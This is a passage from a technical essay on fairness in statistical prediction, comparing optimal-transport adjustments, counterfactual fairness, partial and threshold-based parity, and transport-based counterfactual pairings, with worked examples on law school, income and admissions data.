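Ability is continuous, so almost no two people share an exact value. The algorithm therefore divides ability into intervals and applies transport within each. Wide intervals mix people of different ability, and narrow ones contain too few people to rank reliably. With the best choice of width, the guaranteed bound on the counterfactual gap is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many people. In simulations, the gap stayed near zero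 when the smaller group made up at least 5% of the sample, but rose sharply below that share.

### When inferred ability carries the group label

Real data do not record ability, so Generali Lince and colleagues estimated it in two ways for the law school data, with race (Black or white) as the group label. One estimate came from the causal model of Kusner and colleagues, and the other from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that here compresses each student's record into a single number and learns to reconstruct the record from it. All results are relative to the unadjusted model, which scores 1 on each measure.

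| Source of ability estimate | Method | Typical error | Counterfactual gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Prediction from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Transport over whole groups | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Transport at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | Prediction from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.400 | 0.687 |
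| Neural network | Transport over whole groups | 1.024 | 16.600 | 0.007 |
| Neural network | Transport at equal ability | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

Conditioning on the causal model's estimates of ability leaves a counterfactual gap one-tenth as large as whole-group transport does, with almost no extra error. Whole-group transport alone removes 91% of the original gap, so the reversal in the synthetic data is far from typical of this dataset. The paper's appendix describes inferring ability partly from first-year grades, which a school would not have for an applicant.

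The neural network's estimates tell a different story. Transport at equal ability leaves 77% of the parity gap, which should be impossible if ability has the same distribution in both groups. The supposed ability score must therefore contain information about race. Conditioning on it compares Black students mostly with white students who have low scores for reasons the method was meant to correct, and changes little. The small increase in error is a symptom of this failure. (The figure of 16.6 looks alarming, but the unadjusted counterfactual gap was only about 0.0005 on these estimates.)

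Generali Lince and colleagues then penalised the network for giving Black and white students different distributions of ability. The parity gap fell to 1% of its original size and the counterfactual gap to 1.4%, while the error rose to 1.027. On the data about crime in US communities, the same change raised the error of transport at equal ability from 1.106 to 1.324, because much of its apparent accuracy had come from group information hidden in the ability estimate.

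Rosenblatt and Witter's result can be used to check an ability estimate. Within this causal model, a large parity gap is evidence that something is wrong with the estimate. A small gap does not show that the estimate is right, because it can have the same distribution in both groups and still be wrong for individuals. The penalty makes the distributions match whether or not the estimate measures ability.

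The guarantee also concerns a counterfactual self whose chance events are redrawn. In a separate law school comparison, the researchers kept each student's chance events fixed and measured how much changing the group label altered the prediction. The difference was 0.136 for the unadjusted model and 0.148 after transport at equal ability. A method trained to remove this difference brought it to zero, with an error of 1.057 against 1.038 for transport. The comparison used ability estimates that violated one of the transport method's assumptions. Even so, the transport method does not give a person with the same chance events the same prediction in both groups.

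### Who is in the data, and what changing race means

Selection can make the assumption of equal ability false even if it holds in the wider population. Silva discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, in which a disability halves the time a student can study. Students who get as far as applying to law school despite it are probably exceptional. A causal model that is fitted to applicants and assumes the same distribution of ability in both groups would treat an average applicant with the disability like an average applicant without it.

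Silva replies that a suitable causal model can account for the first applicant's strength. Suppose two applicants have the same GPA, and the disability never raises anyone's GPA. The applicant with the disability would have done at least as well without it, and the other applicant would have done no better with it. A predictor whose score rises with both potential GPAs, the one with the disability and the one without, therefore ranks the applicant with the disability at least as high. The size of the correction still depends on how the model accounts for who applies.

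The same difficulty affects Kusner and colleagues' second example, which uses 38,609 records of men stopped by New York police in 2014. The model infers a hidden trait called "criminality", which is assumed to be independent of race. If officers stopped men of one race on weaker grounds, the men of that race in the records would have lower criminality on average, and the assumption would be false. The researchers present the model as an illustration without a solid theoretical basis.

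Some critics doubt that the counterfactual question has a clear meaning. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, note that treating race as a cause requires specifying what changing a person's race would involve. Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by changing only how a decision-maker perceives race, for example by altering the name on a job application. Kusner and colleagues regard such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, and treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes. But because an experiment with names leaves the rest of the application unchanged, it tests label-flip consistency and cannot show what the applicant's record would have been if their race had been different.

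### A policy that serves no stated aim

Nilforoshan and colleagues' main objection is to the consequences of causal criteria. They consider a college with limited places that values two things: how many of its students graduate and how many come from an underrepresented group. The value of admitting an applicant with features $x$ is

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot 1[\text{belongs to the group}],$$

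where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight on diversity. They prove that policies satisfying any of several causal criteria, counterfactual fairness among them, are almost always worse than some available alternative for every $\lambda$. "Almost always" has a technical meaning here: the exceptions make up a negligible part of all possible applicant populations. In the admissions example, a causally fair college ends up with fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had.

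An invented example shows how a counterfactually fair policy can lower both the number of disadvantaged students admitted and the number of graduates. A college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Well-prepared applicants graduate 90% of the time and others 50%. The advantaged group has 80 well-prepared applicants and the disadvantaged group has 40. A lottery, which is counterfactually fair, admits about 50 people from each group, and about 74 of those admitted graduate. Suppose the college instead admits 45 well-prepared applicants from the advantaged group, and all 40 well-prepared applicants plus 15 others from the disadvantaged group. It then admits 55 disadvantaged students, and 84 of those admitted graduate.

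Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that one prominent causal definition of fairness permits only a lottery, so a lottery is a reasonable example of a causally fair policy. Their version of counterfactual fairness shows how a causal definition can lead to a lottery. Suppose the chance of admission depends on race and test score, any applicant might have had any score in the other group, and the highest chance anyone has is 70%. For an applicant with that chance, fairness requires the average chance over the scores they might have had in the other group to be 70% too. Since no chance exceeds 70%, this is possible only if everyone in the other group has a 70% chance. The same argument, starting from that group, shows that everyone in the first group must also have a 70% chance.

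The argument depends on uncertainty about what an applicant would have scored in the other group. In Generali Lince and colleagues' model, ability can be determined exactly from the features, so an applicant's possible counterfactual records all belong to people of the same ability. Predictions can then still differ between people of different ability. A college that sees only race and one test score probably can't determine ability exactly.

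The comparison also covers only graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks that each applicant has a claim not to lose a place because of race could accept fewer graduates to respect that claim. They might also object to the better policy, which in the invented case turns away 35 well-prepared applicants from the advantaged group while admitting 15 less prepared ones from the other. The theorem doesn't refute this position, but it makes it harder to defend counterfactual fairness as a way of helping the disadvantaged group.

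Silva answers that counterfactual fairness was never meant to produce the best allocation of places by itself. It restricts the information that a prediction may use. A college can predict first-year grades under that restriction and then consider other aims when deciding whom to admit, such as a minimum intake from some background. This meets the objection for predictions, but it gives up counterfactual fairness as a test of decisions, because once the college adds a target that depends on group membership, an applicant's result may again change with their group label.

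Silva takes more seriously the worry that a fair prediction may not help the person who receives it. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced is more likely to default, whatever the bank predicts. Silva suggests that the bank first use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and then rank the remaining applicants by their counterfactually fair scores. Governments or charities could also cover part of the losses, so that borrowers who faced worse odds through no fault of their own don't bear most of the cost of failure.

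## The case for partial or conditional adjustment

Full alignment gives people with equal raw scores different results, while making no adjustment leaves the whole gap between the groups. An organisation can instead narrow the gap without closing it, close it only in the part of the scale where decisions fall, or close it only among people who share a relevant trait. Researchers recommend these options mostly because they lose less accuracy. There is also a moral case, because if equal rank and equal score each give people some claim to equal treatment, a compromise can give weight to both.

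### Moving everyone part of the way

The simplest compromise moves each person the same fraction of the distance to their fully aligned score. Chzhen and Schreuder (2022), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, describe it by the share $a$ of the original squared Wasserstein disparity that may remain:

$$\text{adjusted} = \sqrt{a}\,\times\,\text{raw} + (1-\sqrt{a})\,\times\,\text{fully aligned}.$$

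The square root appears because multiplying the gap at every rank by $\sqrt{a}$ multiplies the squared distance by $a$. Zehlike and colleagues write $\theta$ for the fraction of the way that scores move, so $\theta = 1-\sqrt{a}$.

In the two-group example, $a = 1/4$ moves every score halfway to full alignment. A raw score of 60 becomes 57.5 in A and 65 in B, so the gap between people with the same raw score is 7.5 points, compared with 15 under full alignment. The squared distance between the groups falls by three-quarters, from 125 to 31.25. The mean squared change in scores is 7.8, a quarter of the 31.25 under full alignment.

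A short calculation by Wang and colleagues explains why this is a good bargain. Let $D(u)$ be the difference between the two groups' raw scores at rank $u$, and $d(u)$ the difference after adjustment. The cheapest rules leave the weighted average of the two groups' scores at each rank where it was, because changing it adds error without bringing the groups closer. The mean squared change is then

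$$p_1 p_2 \int_0^1 \big(D(u) - d(u)\big)^2\,du .$$

Designing a partial adjustment therefore means choosing the remaining gap $d$. Halving the gap everywhere costs a quarter as much as removing it.

In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince and colleagues reach the same straight line by putting a price on disparity. They add $\lambda$ times the squared Wasserstein distance between the groups to the prediction error and minimise the total. The weight on the raw score is then

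$$\sqrt{a} = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + \lambda}.$$

For groups of equal size, a penalty coefficient of 0.25 gives the halfway rule. If one group makes up only 5% of the population, the same coefficient puts 16% of the weight on the raw score. Aligning a small group requires large changes to only a few people's scores, so the same penalty produces more alignment.

### The distance decides who moves

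The straight line follows from measuring disparity by squared differences. Wang and colleagues also limit two other distances between the groups, and each distance produces a different rule for the gap at a given rank.

- A limit on the root-mean-square gap (the distance $W_2$) shrinks every gap by the same factor, which is the straight line again.
- A limit on the average absolute gap ($W_1$) subtracts a fixed number of points from every gap and closes any gap smaller than that number. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
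- A limit on the largest gap ($W_\infty$) cuts every larger gap down to the limit and leaves smaller ones alone. This is clipping.

In the two-group example, members of A and B who are $z$ standard deviations above their group's mean have raw scores that differ by $10 + 5z$. The table shows how much of that gap remains under each rule. For a fair comparison, all three rules have the same mean squared change, 7.8. At that level, soft-thresholding subtracts 6 points from the gap, and clipping limits it to 6.8.

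| Position $z$ | Raw gap | After shrinking | After soft-thresholding | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 6.8 |

Soft-thresholding gives exact parity to about a fifth of each group, near the bottom, where the gap was already small. Clipping leaves about a quarter of each group untouched and concentrates the change at the top. An organisation that hires only from the top of the list would see very different results from the two rules, even though both reduce accuracy by the same amount.

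The rules also differ in how far apart they move people with equal raw scores. At a raw score of 60, the same-score gap is 7.5 points under shrinking, 6 under soft-thresholding and 8.2 under clipping. Soft-thresholding narrows no gap between the groups by more than the threshold, and the two groups share that movement, so two people with the same raw score never end up further apart than the threshold. Someone mainly worried about large same-score gaps therefore has a reason to prefer soft-thresholding, although it leaves the widest group gaps mostly in place.

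Wang and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data with two groups of equal size. Halving the permitted $W_2$ distance removed almost half the gap on new data and increased error by only about a quarter as much as full alignment did, as the formula predicts. In a second simulation, where the groups differed most in their upper tails, clipping left about 62% of ranks unchanged in a typical run.

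They also predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 Californian adults, with white and non-white people as the groups. The unadjusted model explained 58.2% of the variation. Full alignment lowered this by 0.8 percentage points and removed more than 90% of the gap on test data. Keeping about half of the original gap recovered 61% of the lost accuracy, under both shrinking and soft-thresholding, compared with the 73% predicted by the formula. Part of the shortfall comes from estimating ranks on one sample and applying them to another, which seems to account for about a tenth of the total loss.

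Near-parity may be worth a 0.8-point loss in accuracy, so accuracy is a weak argument for adjusting only partially. Anyone who objects to full alignment in this case probably objects to the gap it creates between people from different groups who had the same original score.

With more than two groups, a common tolerance affects some groups more than others. In a simulation with groups making up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the smallest group's scores moved almost three times as far as the largest group's when the tolerance was half the original gap. Wang and colleagues compared white, Black and Asian adults in the Californian data, using a sample that was about three-quarters white. The widest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance, so a rule that compared each group only with the white majority would not have measured it.

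### Exact parity for some people

All the distances so far measure how far apart scores are. Total variation measures how much of one group's distribution has no match in the other, however far apart the unmatched scores are. Moving two people's scores closer together does not reduce total variation unless the scores become equal.

Generali Lince and colleagues work out the best rule when total variation carries the price $\lambda$. It pairs members of the two groups. If a pair's raw scores $h_1$ and $h_2$ satisfy

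$$p_1 p_2 (h_1 - h_2)^2 \le \lambda,$$

both people get the weighted average of the two scores. Otherwise both keep their raw scores. The pairing minimises the total cost, with the cost of any pair capped at $\lambda$, so it need not match people by rank.

In the list of ten salaries, suppose the penalty is set so that pairs merge only if their scores are within 5 points. The woman on 32 and the man on 34 both get 33, and the woman on 36 and the man on 40 both get 38. The woman and the man on 44 are paired and stay at 44. The other four people keep their raw scores. Six of the ten people now have an exact counterpart in the other group, up from two, and nobody has moved by more than 2 points.

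The two people who score 44 are treated equally here, whereas full alignment puts them 6 points apart. This isn't a general property of the method. As the penalty rises, the rule approaches full alignment and the gap between people with the same score returns.

Generali Lince and colleagues call the Wasserstein penalty egalitarian, since everyone shares in reducing the gap, and the total variation penalty sufficientarian, after the view that people should have enough. The second label is generous, because sufficientarians give priority to people below some adequate level, while this penalty gives parity to those whose predictions need the least change. People at the extremes, where the groups differ most, may get no adjustment at all.

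The rule also seems hard to learn from data. On law school and crime data, Generali Lince and colleagues found that the Wasserstein penalty gave a better trade-off than the total variation penalty, even when they measured fairness by total variation. This could not happen if the distributions were known perfectly, so the problem must lie in estimation. Abrupt switches between merging and not merging are a likely cause.

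### Parity above a threshold

Many scores matter only near the top. A hospital may give intensive monitoring to patients above some level of risk, and a housing office may have homes for only the highest-ranked applicants. For such cases, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' distributions to match only above a threshold $c$. They also fix the share $k$ of each group that must fall at or below it. The best adjusted score for a person of rank $u$ in group $s$ is

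$$\begin{cases} \min\{c,\; Q_s(u)\} & \text{if } u \le k, \\ \max\{c,\; \sum_{s'} p_{s'} Q_{s'}(u)\} & \text{if } u > k. \end{cases}$$

People above rank $k$ get their fully aligned score, or $c$ if that is higher. Everyone else keeps their raw score unless it exceeds $c$, in which case they get $c$. (If the aligned score at rank $k$ is below $c$, the people just above that rank need a tiny extra push to clear the threshold.)

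In the two-group example, partial adjustment can place 25.2% of each group above a threshold of 60, the same share as under full alignment. Half of A and three-quarters of B keep their raw scores, whereas full alignment changes almost everyone's. The mean squared change is 18.9, about 60% of that under full alignment. The reduction is modest because the gap between these groups is widest among their highest scorers.

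For anyone near the cut-off, though, little has improved. The organisation accepts the same people as it would after full alignment, so the same members of A lose their places to members of B with lower raw scores. The threshold also creates new oddities within each group. Everyone in A with a raw score between 60 and 66.7, about a quarter of the group, now has a score of exactly 60, so the adjusted scores no longer rank them. In B, someone with a raw score of 53.2 keeps it, while someone with 53.4 rises to just over 60. Under full alignment, two members of the same group with raw scores this close never ended up more than 0.3 points apart.

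Le Nhat and colleagues also describe a version in which the algorithm chooses $k$ to minimise error. In the two-group example, only 13.7% of each group would then score above 60, about half as many people as before. Error falls only slightly, from 18.9 to 17.4. Lowering members of A to the threshold often adds less error than raising members of B above it, so the algorithm achieves parity largely by rejecting people. An employer who wanted to spare individuals would probably not choose this outcome, but might not notice that the software had chosen it.

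Le Nhat and colleagues prove that, for any model, the method's expected gap between groups above the threshold shrinks with the square root of the size of the unlabelled sample. They tested the method with random forests on law students' grades, crime rates in US communities, and house prices in California, where the groups were the north and south of the state. Lowering the threshold, which extended parity to more of the scale, increased error and reduced the overall gap between the groups.

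### Moving only the top of one group

*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the disadvantaged group's scores. It computes the transport map from that group's scores to the advantaged group's, then applies it only to the top share $\lambda$ of the disadvantaged group. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves all scores unchanged, and setting it to 1 applies the map to the whole disadvantaged group.

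Suppose a model predicts who has a disease. Liu and colleagues measure unfairness as the difference between two chances: that a sick person from group $a$ scores above a healthy person from group $b$, and that a sick person from $b$ scores above a healthy person from $a$. Reducing this difference is a different aim from demographic parity. They adjust the scores of the top scorers because those people are the most likely to be sick, and raising healthy people's scores would only make the ranking less accurate.

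The tests used simulated data and three real datasets: 45,211 customers of a bank's marketing campaign, 7,214 criminal defendants, and 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism. On the simulated, bank and criminal justice data, FairPOT ranked people more accurately than the competing adjustments at every level of unfairness. On the autism data, full alignment to a barycenter left a smaller gap between groups than FairPOT did, but lost much more accuracy. FairPOT took six minutes to compute on the autism data, compared with 35 for a rival method that reorders people directly.

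Liu and colleagues then looked only at the top-scoring 10% of autism records and the top 30% in the other datasets. They report that accuracy and fairness improved together over much of the range. However, they had first trained a second model specifically to rank the top scorers well, and they compared the result with the original model. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from the retraining rather than from the transport step.

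Moving fewer people can widen the gap between people with equal raw scores. Suppose FairPOT moved the top quarter of B in the two-group example. A member of B with a raw score of 60 would move to 80, the score of their equal-ranked counterpart in A, while a member of A with a raw score of 60 would stay there. The gap between them would be 20 points, compared with 15 under full alignment to the barycenter, because B's scores would move all the way to A's instead of both groups moving partway.

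Whether a higher score helps the person who receives it depends on what the score predicts. In the criminal justice data, Liu and colleagues treat women as the disadvantaged group because the model is worse at ranking women who reoffend above men who do not. Women also tend to have lower predicted risks, so moving the highest-scoring women towards the men's distribution would tend to raise their predicted risk of reoffending. That may make the ranking more even, but it would harm any woman who stayed in prison because of it.

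### Parity among people with the same income

Conditional demographic parity can also condition on a recorded trait, such as income, instead of inferred ability. A lender might require parity between racial groups at each income level and accept any overall gap that results from income differences. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) uses transport to measure departures from this requirement and to correct them.

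The transport formula is the same as the one for people of equal ability, except that income replaces ability. But income, unlike ability in that model, may be distributed differently in the two groups, so closing the gap at every income level may not close the overall gap. Suppose a lender approves 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners in both groups. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are high earners, the lender approves 68% of the first group and 52% of the second.

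This approach can treat the two earlier salary examples differently. In one, the market paid women 10% less than men with the same CV, so parity among people with equal CVs would close the gap. In the other, men and women with equal experience already had equal predicted salaries, so parity at each level of experience would change nothing, and the man and woman with 12 years' experience would both keep their predicted salary of 42,000.

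The case for conditional adjustment depends on which traits justify a difference. If women have less recorded experience because employers passed them over, conditioning on experience means that past treatment becomes a reason to pay them less. Conditioning on more traits also makes parity easier to satisfy, so a firm that conditions on enough of them could excuse almost any gap.

Adding traits also makes the estimates worse. Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the remaining parity gap is 6 percentage points when the smaller group has 10,000 people in the unlabelled sample. Five income bands, four levels of education and three regions make 60 strata. If the 10,000 people were spread evenly, each stratum would contain about 167, and the bound would rise to 46 points. Real samples are less even, so some strata may contain nobody from one of the groups, which leaves no one to compare. Wider income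 bands would put more people in each stratum but, like wide intervals of ability, would group together people who differ.

Adjusting scores within income bands can also treat individuals unevenly in new ways. Two women with the same raw score but slightly different incomes may fall into different bands, rank differently within them, and so receive different adjusted scores, whereas full alignment would have given them the same score.

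### Two complaints about a compromise

Someone who thinks the raw scores are distorted will object that a partial correction leaves part of an injustice in place. Reporting the correction as a share of squared disparity can also make it sound more complete than it is. In the two-group example, moving everyone halfway removes three-quarters of the squared disparity. But with a cut-off of 60, the organisation still accepts 38.8% of A and 11.5% of B. The difference in acceptance rates falls from 47.7 percentage points to 27.3, so more than half of it remains.

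Someone who trusts the raw scores will object that partial adjustment is still unfair, though less so, because people with equal raw scores get different adjusted ones. The member of A with a raw score of 60 ends up 7.5 points behind the member of B with the same score. Xu and Strohmer prove that, on the optimal path, only leaving the scores unchanged avoids such gaps.

The best answer to both is uncertainty about which scores are right. Suppose someone thinks the raw scores are as likely to be right as the fully aligned scores, which would be right if bias explained the whole gap. The average of the two then has the smallest expected squared error, and this is the halfway rule. More generally, $\sqrt{a}$ should equal the probability that the raw scores are right. Partial adjustment is then a best guess under uncertainty, and better evidence should move it towards one end or the other. The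 argument doesn't apply to someone who supports parity for reasons that don't depend on bias.

### Who should choose, and on what grounds

Wang and colleagues advise choosing the tolerance with validation data, which is held back from training. This shows how much accuracy is lost at each tolerance and whether the gap on new people is as small as intended, but not how large a gap is acceptable. If the recorded outcomes carry the bias that parity is meant to correct, even the measured loss of accuracy is misleading.

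Under squared error and the straight-line rule, closing the first half of the gap always accounts for a quarter of the total increase in error, and closing the second half accounts for three-quarters. Wang and colleagues count avoiding the steep part of this increase as the practical value of a tolerance. But the split is the same whether the gap reflects bias, real differences or both, so the shape of the curve gives no reason to think that the second half of the gap is more acceptable than the first.

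It also matters whether the standard is relative or absolute. Chzhen and Schreuder's $a$ is relative to the original disparity, so a model that starts with a wider gap may keep a wider one. Wang and colleagues' tolerance is an absolute limit, which is the same for all models, but someone must decide how large a gap in salary or risk is tolerable. An absolute limit suits a regulator who has to compare firms, since a firm can't meet it more easily by starting from a worse model.

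Le Nhat and colleagues warn that a badly chosen threshold or share could hide deeper inequities, and they call for expert oversight and testing in each field of use. Experts can help establish how distorted the scores are and where decisions fall on the scale. But how to weigh a group's remaining disadvantage against an individual's complaint is a political question, and the people who build the model have no special standing to answer it. Dwork and colleagues wanted a public body to set the measure of similarity openly and revise it over time. The case for setting the degree of adjustment the same way is at least as strong, because a single number can shift thousands of decisions without anyone outside the firm knowing it exists.

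## Whether matching by rank shows what a person would have been in the other group

In the ten-score list, optimal transport gives the woman who scored 44 the same adjusted score as the man who scored 48, because both rank 0.8 within their groups. If she would have scored 48 as a man, this match is right on both the equal-rank view and the causal view. If she would have scored 44 or 60 as a man, then on the causal view she is being treated like the wrong man.

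### Keeping the same quantile

The pairing is right if people keep their quantile when their group changes. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, build a method on this assumption. They write each feature as

$$x = g(\text{causes of } x,\ U),$$

where $U$ lies between 0 and 1 and $g$ increases with $U$. The causes can include the group label and other features, and $U$ is the person's rank among people who share those causes. Quantile preservation means that $U$ stays the same when the group label changes. If education depends only on sex and $U$, a woman with more education than 60% of women would, as a man, have had more than 60% of men. For a single score that depends on nothing else in the model, this is exactly the transport map.

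The assumption allows group membership to change people's scores but not their order within the group. It therefore rules out that the two university applicants would have swapped places as men, or that an ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. Luck could also violate the assumption, since chance events could make two people swap places in their lives as members of the other group.

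Plečko and Meinshausen give several reasons for accepting the assumption. Matching quantiles changes the data least. Much of what a model treats as noise comes from unmeasured causes, such as genes and parenting, that would have been the same in the other group. They also say it would be hard to argue that very successful people should lose their high position in the counterfactual world. Only the point about unmeasured causes bears on whether the assumption is true, and it is weaker for parenting than for genes because parents may treat sons and daughters differently.

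If the assumption of quantile preservation is false, a model trained on data adapted in this way still satisfies parity, provided that nothing in the causal model influences the group label and the adaptation exempts no features. An organisation that wants only parity therefore does not need the assumption to be true, but any claim about what a particular person would have received could be wrong if it is false.

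For yes/no features, even quantile preservation doesn't determine a single counterpart. If 60% of women and 40% of men have no degree, the method matches a woman without a degree to a man without one with probability two-thirds, and to a man with one with probability one-third.

### Why the scores can't confirm it

Plečko and Meinshausen concede that the assumption is "not testable, not even in principle". Nobody has a score in both groups, so the five women in the ten-score list can be matched one-to-one with the five men in 120 ways that all fit the data equally well. The women gain 6.4 points on average in every matching, but the woman who scored 44 could gain 16 points or lose 10, depending on which man she is matched with.

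Even the average depends on the assumption that the women would have had the men's distribution of scores if they had been men. This assumption can fail if the two groups came to be in the data in different ways, for example if only exceptional students with a disability apply to law school.

The size of the possible error depends on $\rho$, the correlation between people's potential scores in the two groups. In the two-group example, if both potential scores are normal, the typical difference between what a member of B would have scored in A and the score that transport assigns is

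$$10\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$$

points. That is 4.5 points for a correlation of 0.9 and 10 points, a full standard deviation in A, for a correlation of 0.5.

### Pairing people on all their features

Most raw scores combine several features, and matching by the combined score can give the wrong counterfactual even if each person would keep their quantile on every feature. Suppose a score adds a test mark to an interview mark, and being a woman halves the test mark but doesn't change the interview mark. One woman has 30 on the test and 10 in the interview, for a total of 40. Another has 20 and 24, for a total of 44. As men, they would have had totals of 70 and 64. Transport on the totals keeps the second woman ahead, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

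De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, pair people on all their features instead. Their counterfactual model is a rule that pairs members of one group with members of the other so that the pairs together reproduce each group's actual distribution of features. The pairing must also work in reverse, so if a man is a woman's counterpart, she is also his. A person may have one counterpart or several, each with a probability. Building such a model requires no knowledge of causes.

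One way to choose the pairing is ordinary optimal transport, which minimises the average squared distance between paired people's features. De Lara and colleagues applied it to body measurements from 247 men and 260 women. The counterpart of a man of 190 cm and 80 kg was a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. Matching height and weight separately by quantile instead produced combinations unrepresentative of women.

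De Lara and colleagues prove that ordinary transport finds the true counterfactuals under these conditions:

- No feature influences the group label, and no hidden cause influences both.
- A person's features and group label together determine their background traits, which leaves no room for chance to be redrawn.
- The features have densities and finite variances.
- The causal map, which takes each person's features to what they would have been in the other group, is the gradient of a convex function.

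The first two conditions imply that the causal map carries one group's distribution exactly onto the other's. By a classical theorem, the optimal transport map is the only gradient of a convex function that does this, so the two maps must be the same.

With one feature, the last condition requires only that the map be increasing, which again means that it preserves quantiles. With several features, it also requires a kind of symmetry. If a person's first feature affects how far their second one moves, the second must affect how far the first moves to the same degree. The condition holds when group membership adds a fixed amount to each feature, as in the common linear causal models. It also holds for the test and interview marks, so transport on both marks would match each woman to her correct counterpart among the men.

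In another of De Lara and colleagues' examples, being in the other group leaves a person's first feature unchanged and adds its square to the second, so someone with a first feature of 3 gains 9 on the second. Ordinary transport can't reproduce this change because the effect runs only from the first feature to the second, even though each person keeps their quantile on the second feature among people with the same first feature.

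De Lara and colleagues also trained predictors to give similar results to people whom ordinary transport had paired. On the law school data, differences in predictions within transport pairs and within causal pairs fell almost identically during training. But the causal model was linear and shifted each score by a constant, which is the case where, by their theorem, the pairings agree. The result confirms that the computation works but doesn't show whether the linear model is true. The model gave some students grade-point averages above the maximum of 4.0.

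### Any pairing gives parity

A rule that gives the same prediction to both members of every pair satisfies parity, whether or not the pairs are true counterfactuals. This is because the pairs cover both groups completely, so if a tenth of the women receive a given prediction, a tenth of the men must receive it too. De Lara and colleagues prove this result for every pairing their definition allows.

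De Lara and colleagues also prove a converse, that any classifier that satisfies parity is fair under some pairing. A firm could therefore build such a classifier first, construct a pairing to suit it, and advertise the result as counterfactually fair. They warn about this misuse and argue that practitioners must be able to justify their pairing. A similar loophole appears in the dispute over whether parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent, except that here the firm invents counterparts instead of a background trait.

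### The effect of units and causal order

Changing the units of a single score does not change the pairing. With several features, the units affect how much each feature counts towards the distance, so changing them can change who is paired with whom.

Suppose women average 12 years of education and a salary of 30,000, with standard deviations of 2 years and 5,000. Men average 14 years and 40,000, with standard deviations of 2 years and 10,000. All the distributions are normal. Education and salary are unrelated among women. Among men their correlation is 0.6, so average salary rises by 3,000 for each extra year of education. One woman has 16 years of education and a salary of 30,000.

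Sequential transport moves one feature at a time, in causal order. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, developed it by combining optimal transport with Plečko and Meinshausen's approach. If education influences salary, the steps are

$$x_1^* = Q_{\text{men}}\big(F_{\text{women}}(x_1)\big), \qquad x_2^* = Q_{\text{men}}\big(F_{\text{women}}(x_2 \mid x_1)\,\big|\,x_1^*\big).$$

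The woman's 16 years of education put her two standard deviations above the women's average, so her male counterpart has 18 years, which is two standard deviations above the men's average. She earns the average salary for a woman with 16 years of education, so he earns the average for a man with 18, which is 52,000.

If salary came first, her salary, which is average for women, would become the men's average of 40,000. Her education is two standard deviations above the average for women with her salary. Among men who earn 40,000, education averages 14 years with a standard deviation of 1.6, so her counterpart would have 17.2 years.

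| Way of finding her counterpart | Years of education | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, education first | 18.0 | 52,000 |
| Sequential, salary first | 17.2 | 40,000 |
| Ordinary transport, salary in thousands | 17.3 | 40,900 |
| Ordinary transport, salary in tens of thousands | 18.0 | 50,900 |

All four maps transform the women's distribution into exactly the men's, so a model that treats the people any one map pairs alike satisfies parity. Yet recording salaries in tens of thousands instead of thousands raises the counterpart's salary by 10,000. Rescaling every feature to a standard range would make the result reproducible, but it wouldn't make the counterpart's salary a better guide to what she would have earned.

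The two causal orders fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge. The choice is fairly easy here, because most people finish their education before they earn their current salary. With dozens of features, experts would have to agree on a whole causal graph. Sequential transport still assumes that people keep their quantile at each step.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues illustrate the effect of causal order with a simulated person whose predicted chance of a positive outcome is 18.2%. Changing only the group label lowers it to 7.6%. Changing the features as well raises it to 61.4% if the first feature influences the second, and to 56.3% if the second influences the first. Ordinary transport gives 56.5%. In this example, changing only the label and changing the features as well lead to opposite conclusions about which group the model favours.

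They then tested the methods on the law school data, assuming that race influences college grades and that both influence the entrance exam score. The outcome was whether a student's first-year grade was above the median. They compared the model's prediction for each Black student with its prediction for that student's white counterpart.

| Average rise in prediction, in percentage points | Plečko and Meinshausen's method | Ordinary transport | Sequential transport |
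|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses race | 38.1 | 37.3 | 37.2 |
| Model that ignores race | 19.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Any pairing that covers both groups gives the same average rise, which is the average prediction for white students minus the average for Black students. Even a random pairing would give this result, apart from sampling error, so the close agreement is not evidence that the methods choose the right counterparts. Comparing predictions for individuals would be a better test. For one student with a predicted chance of 8.8%, four ways of constructing the counterfactual, including a naive baseline, gave predictions between 40.5% and 45.7%.

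Later work on the method makes weaker causal claims. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) points out that drawing race as a variable without causes is a convention and doesn't establish that nothing else influences both race and the features. Without further assumptions, the paper uses the transported features only to break down the differences between groups and does not claim to have found the effects of race.

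### Choosing the pairing openly

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that every model satisfying parity implicitly pairs people across groups, even if its training method doesn't use pairs. If the groups' predictions have the same distribution, people with equal predictions can be matched across groups until nobody is left. When parity holds only approximately, people can still be matched so that their predictions are close on average.

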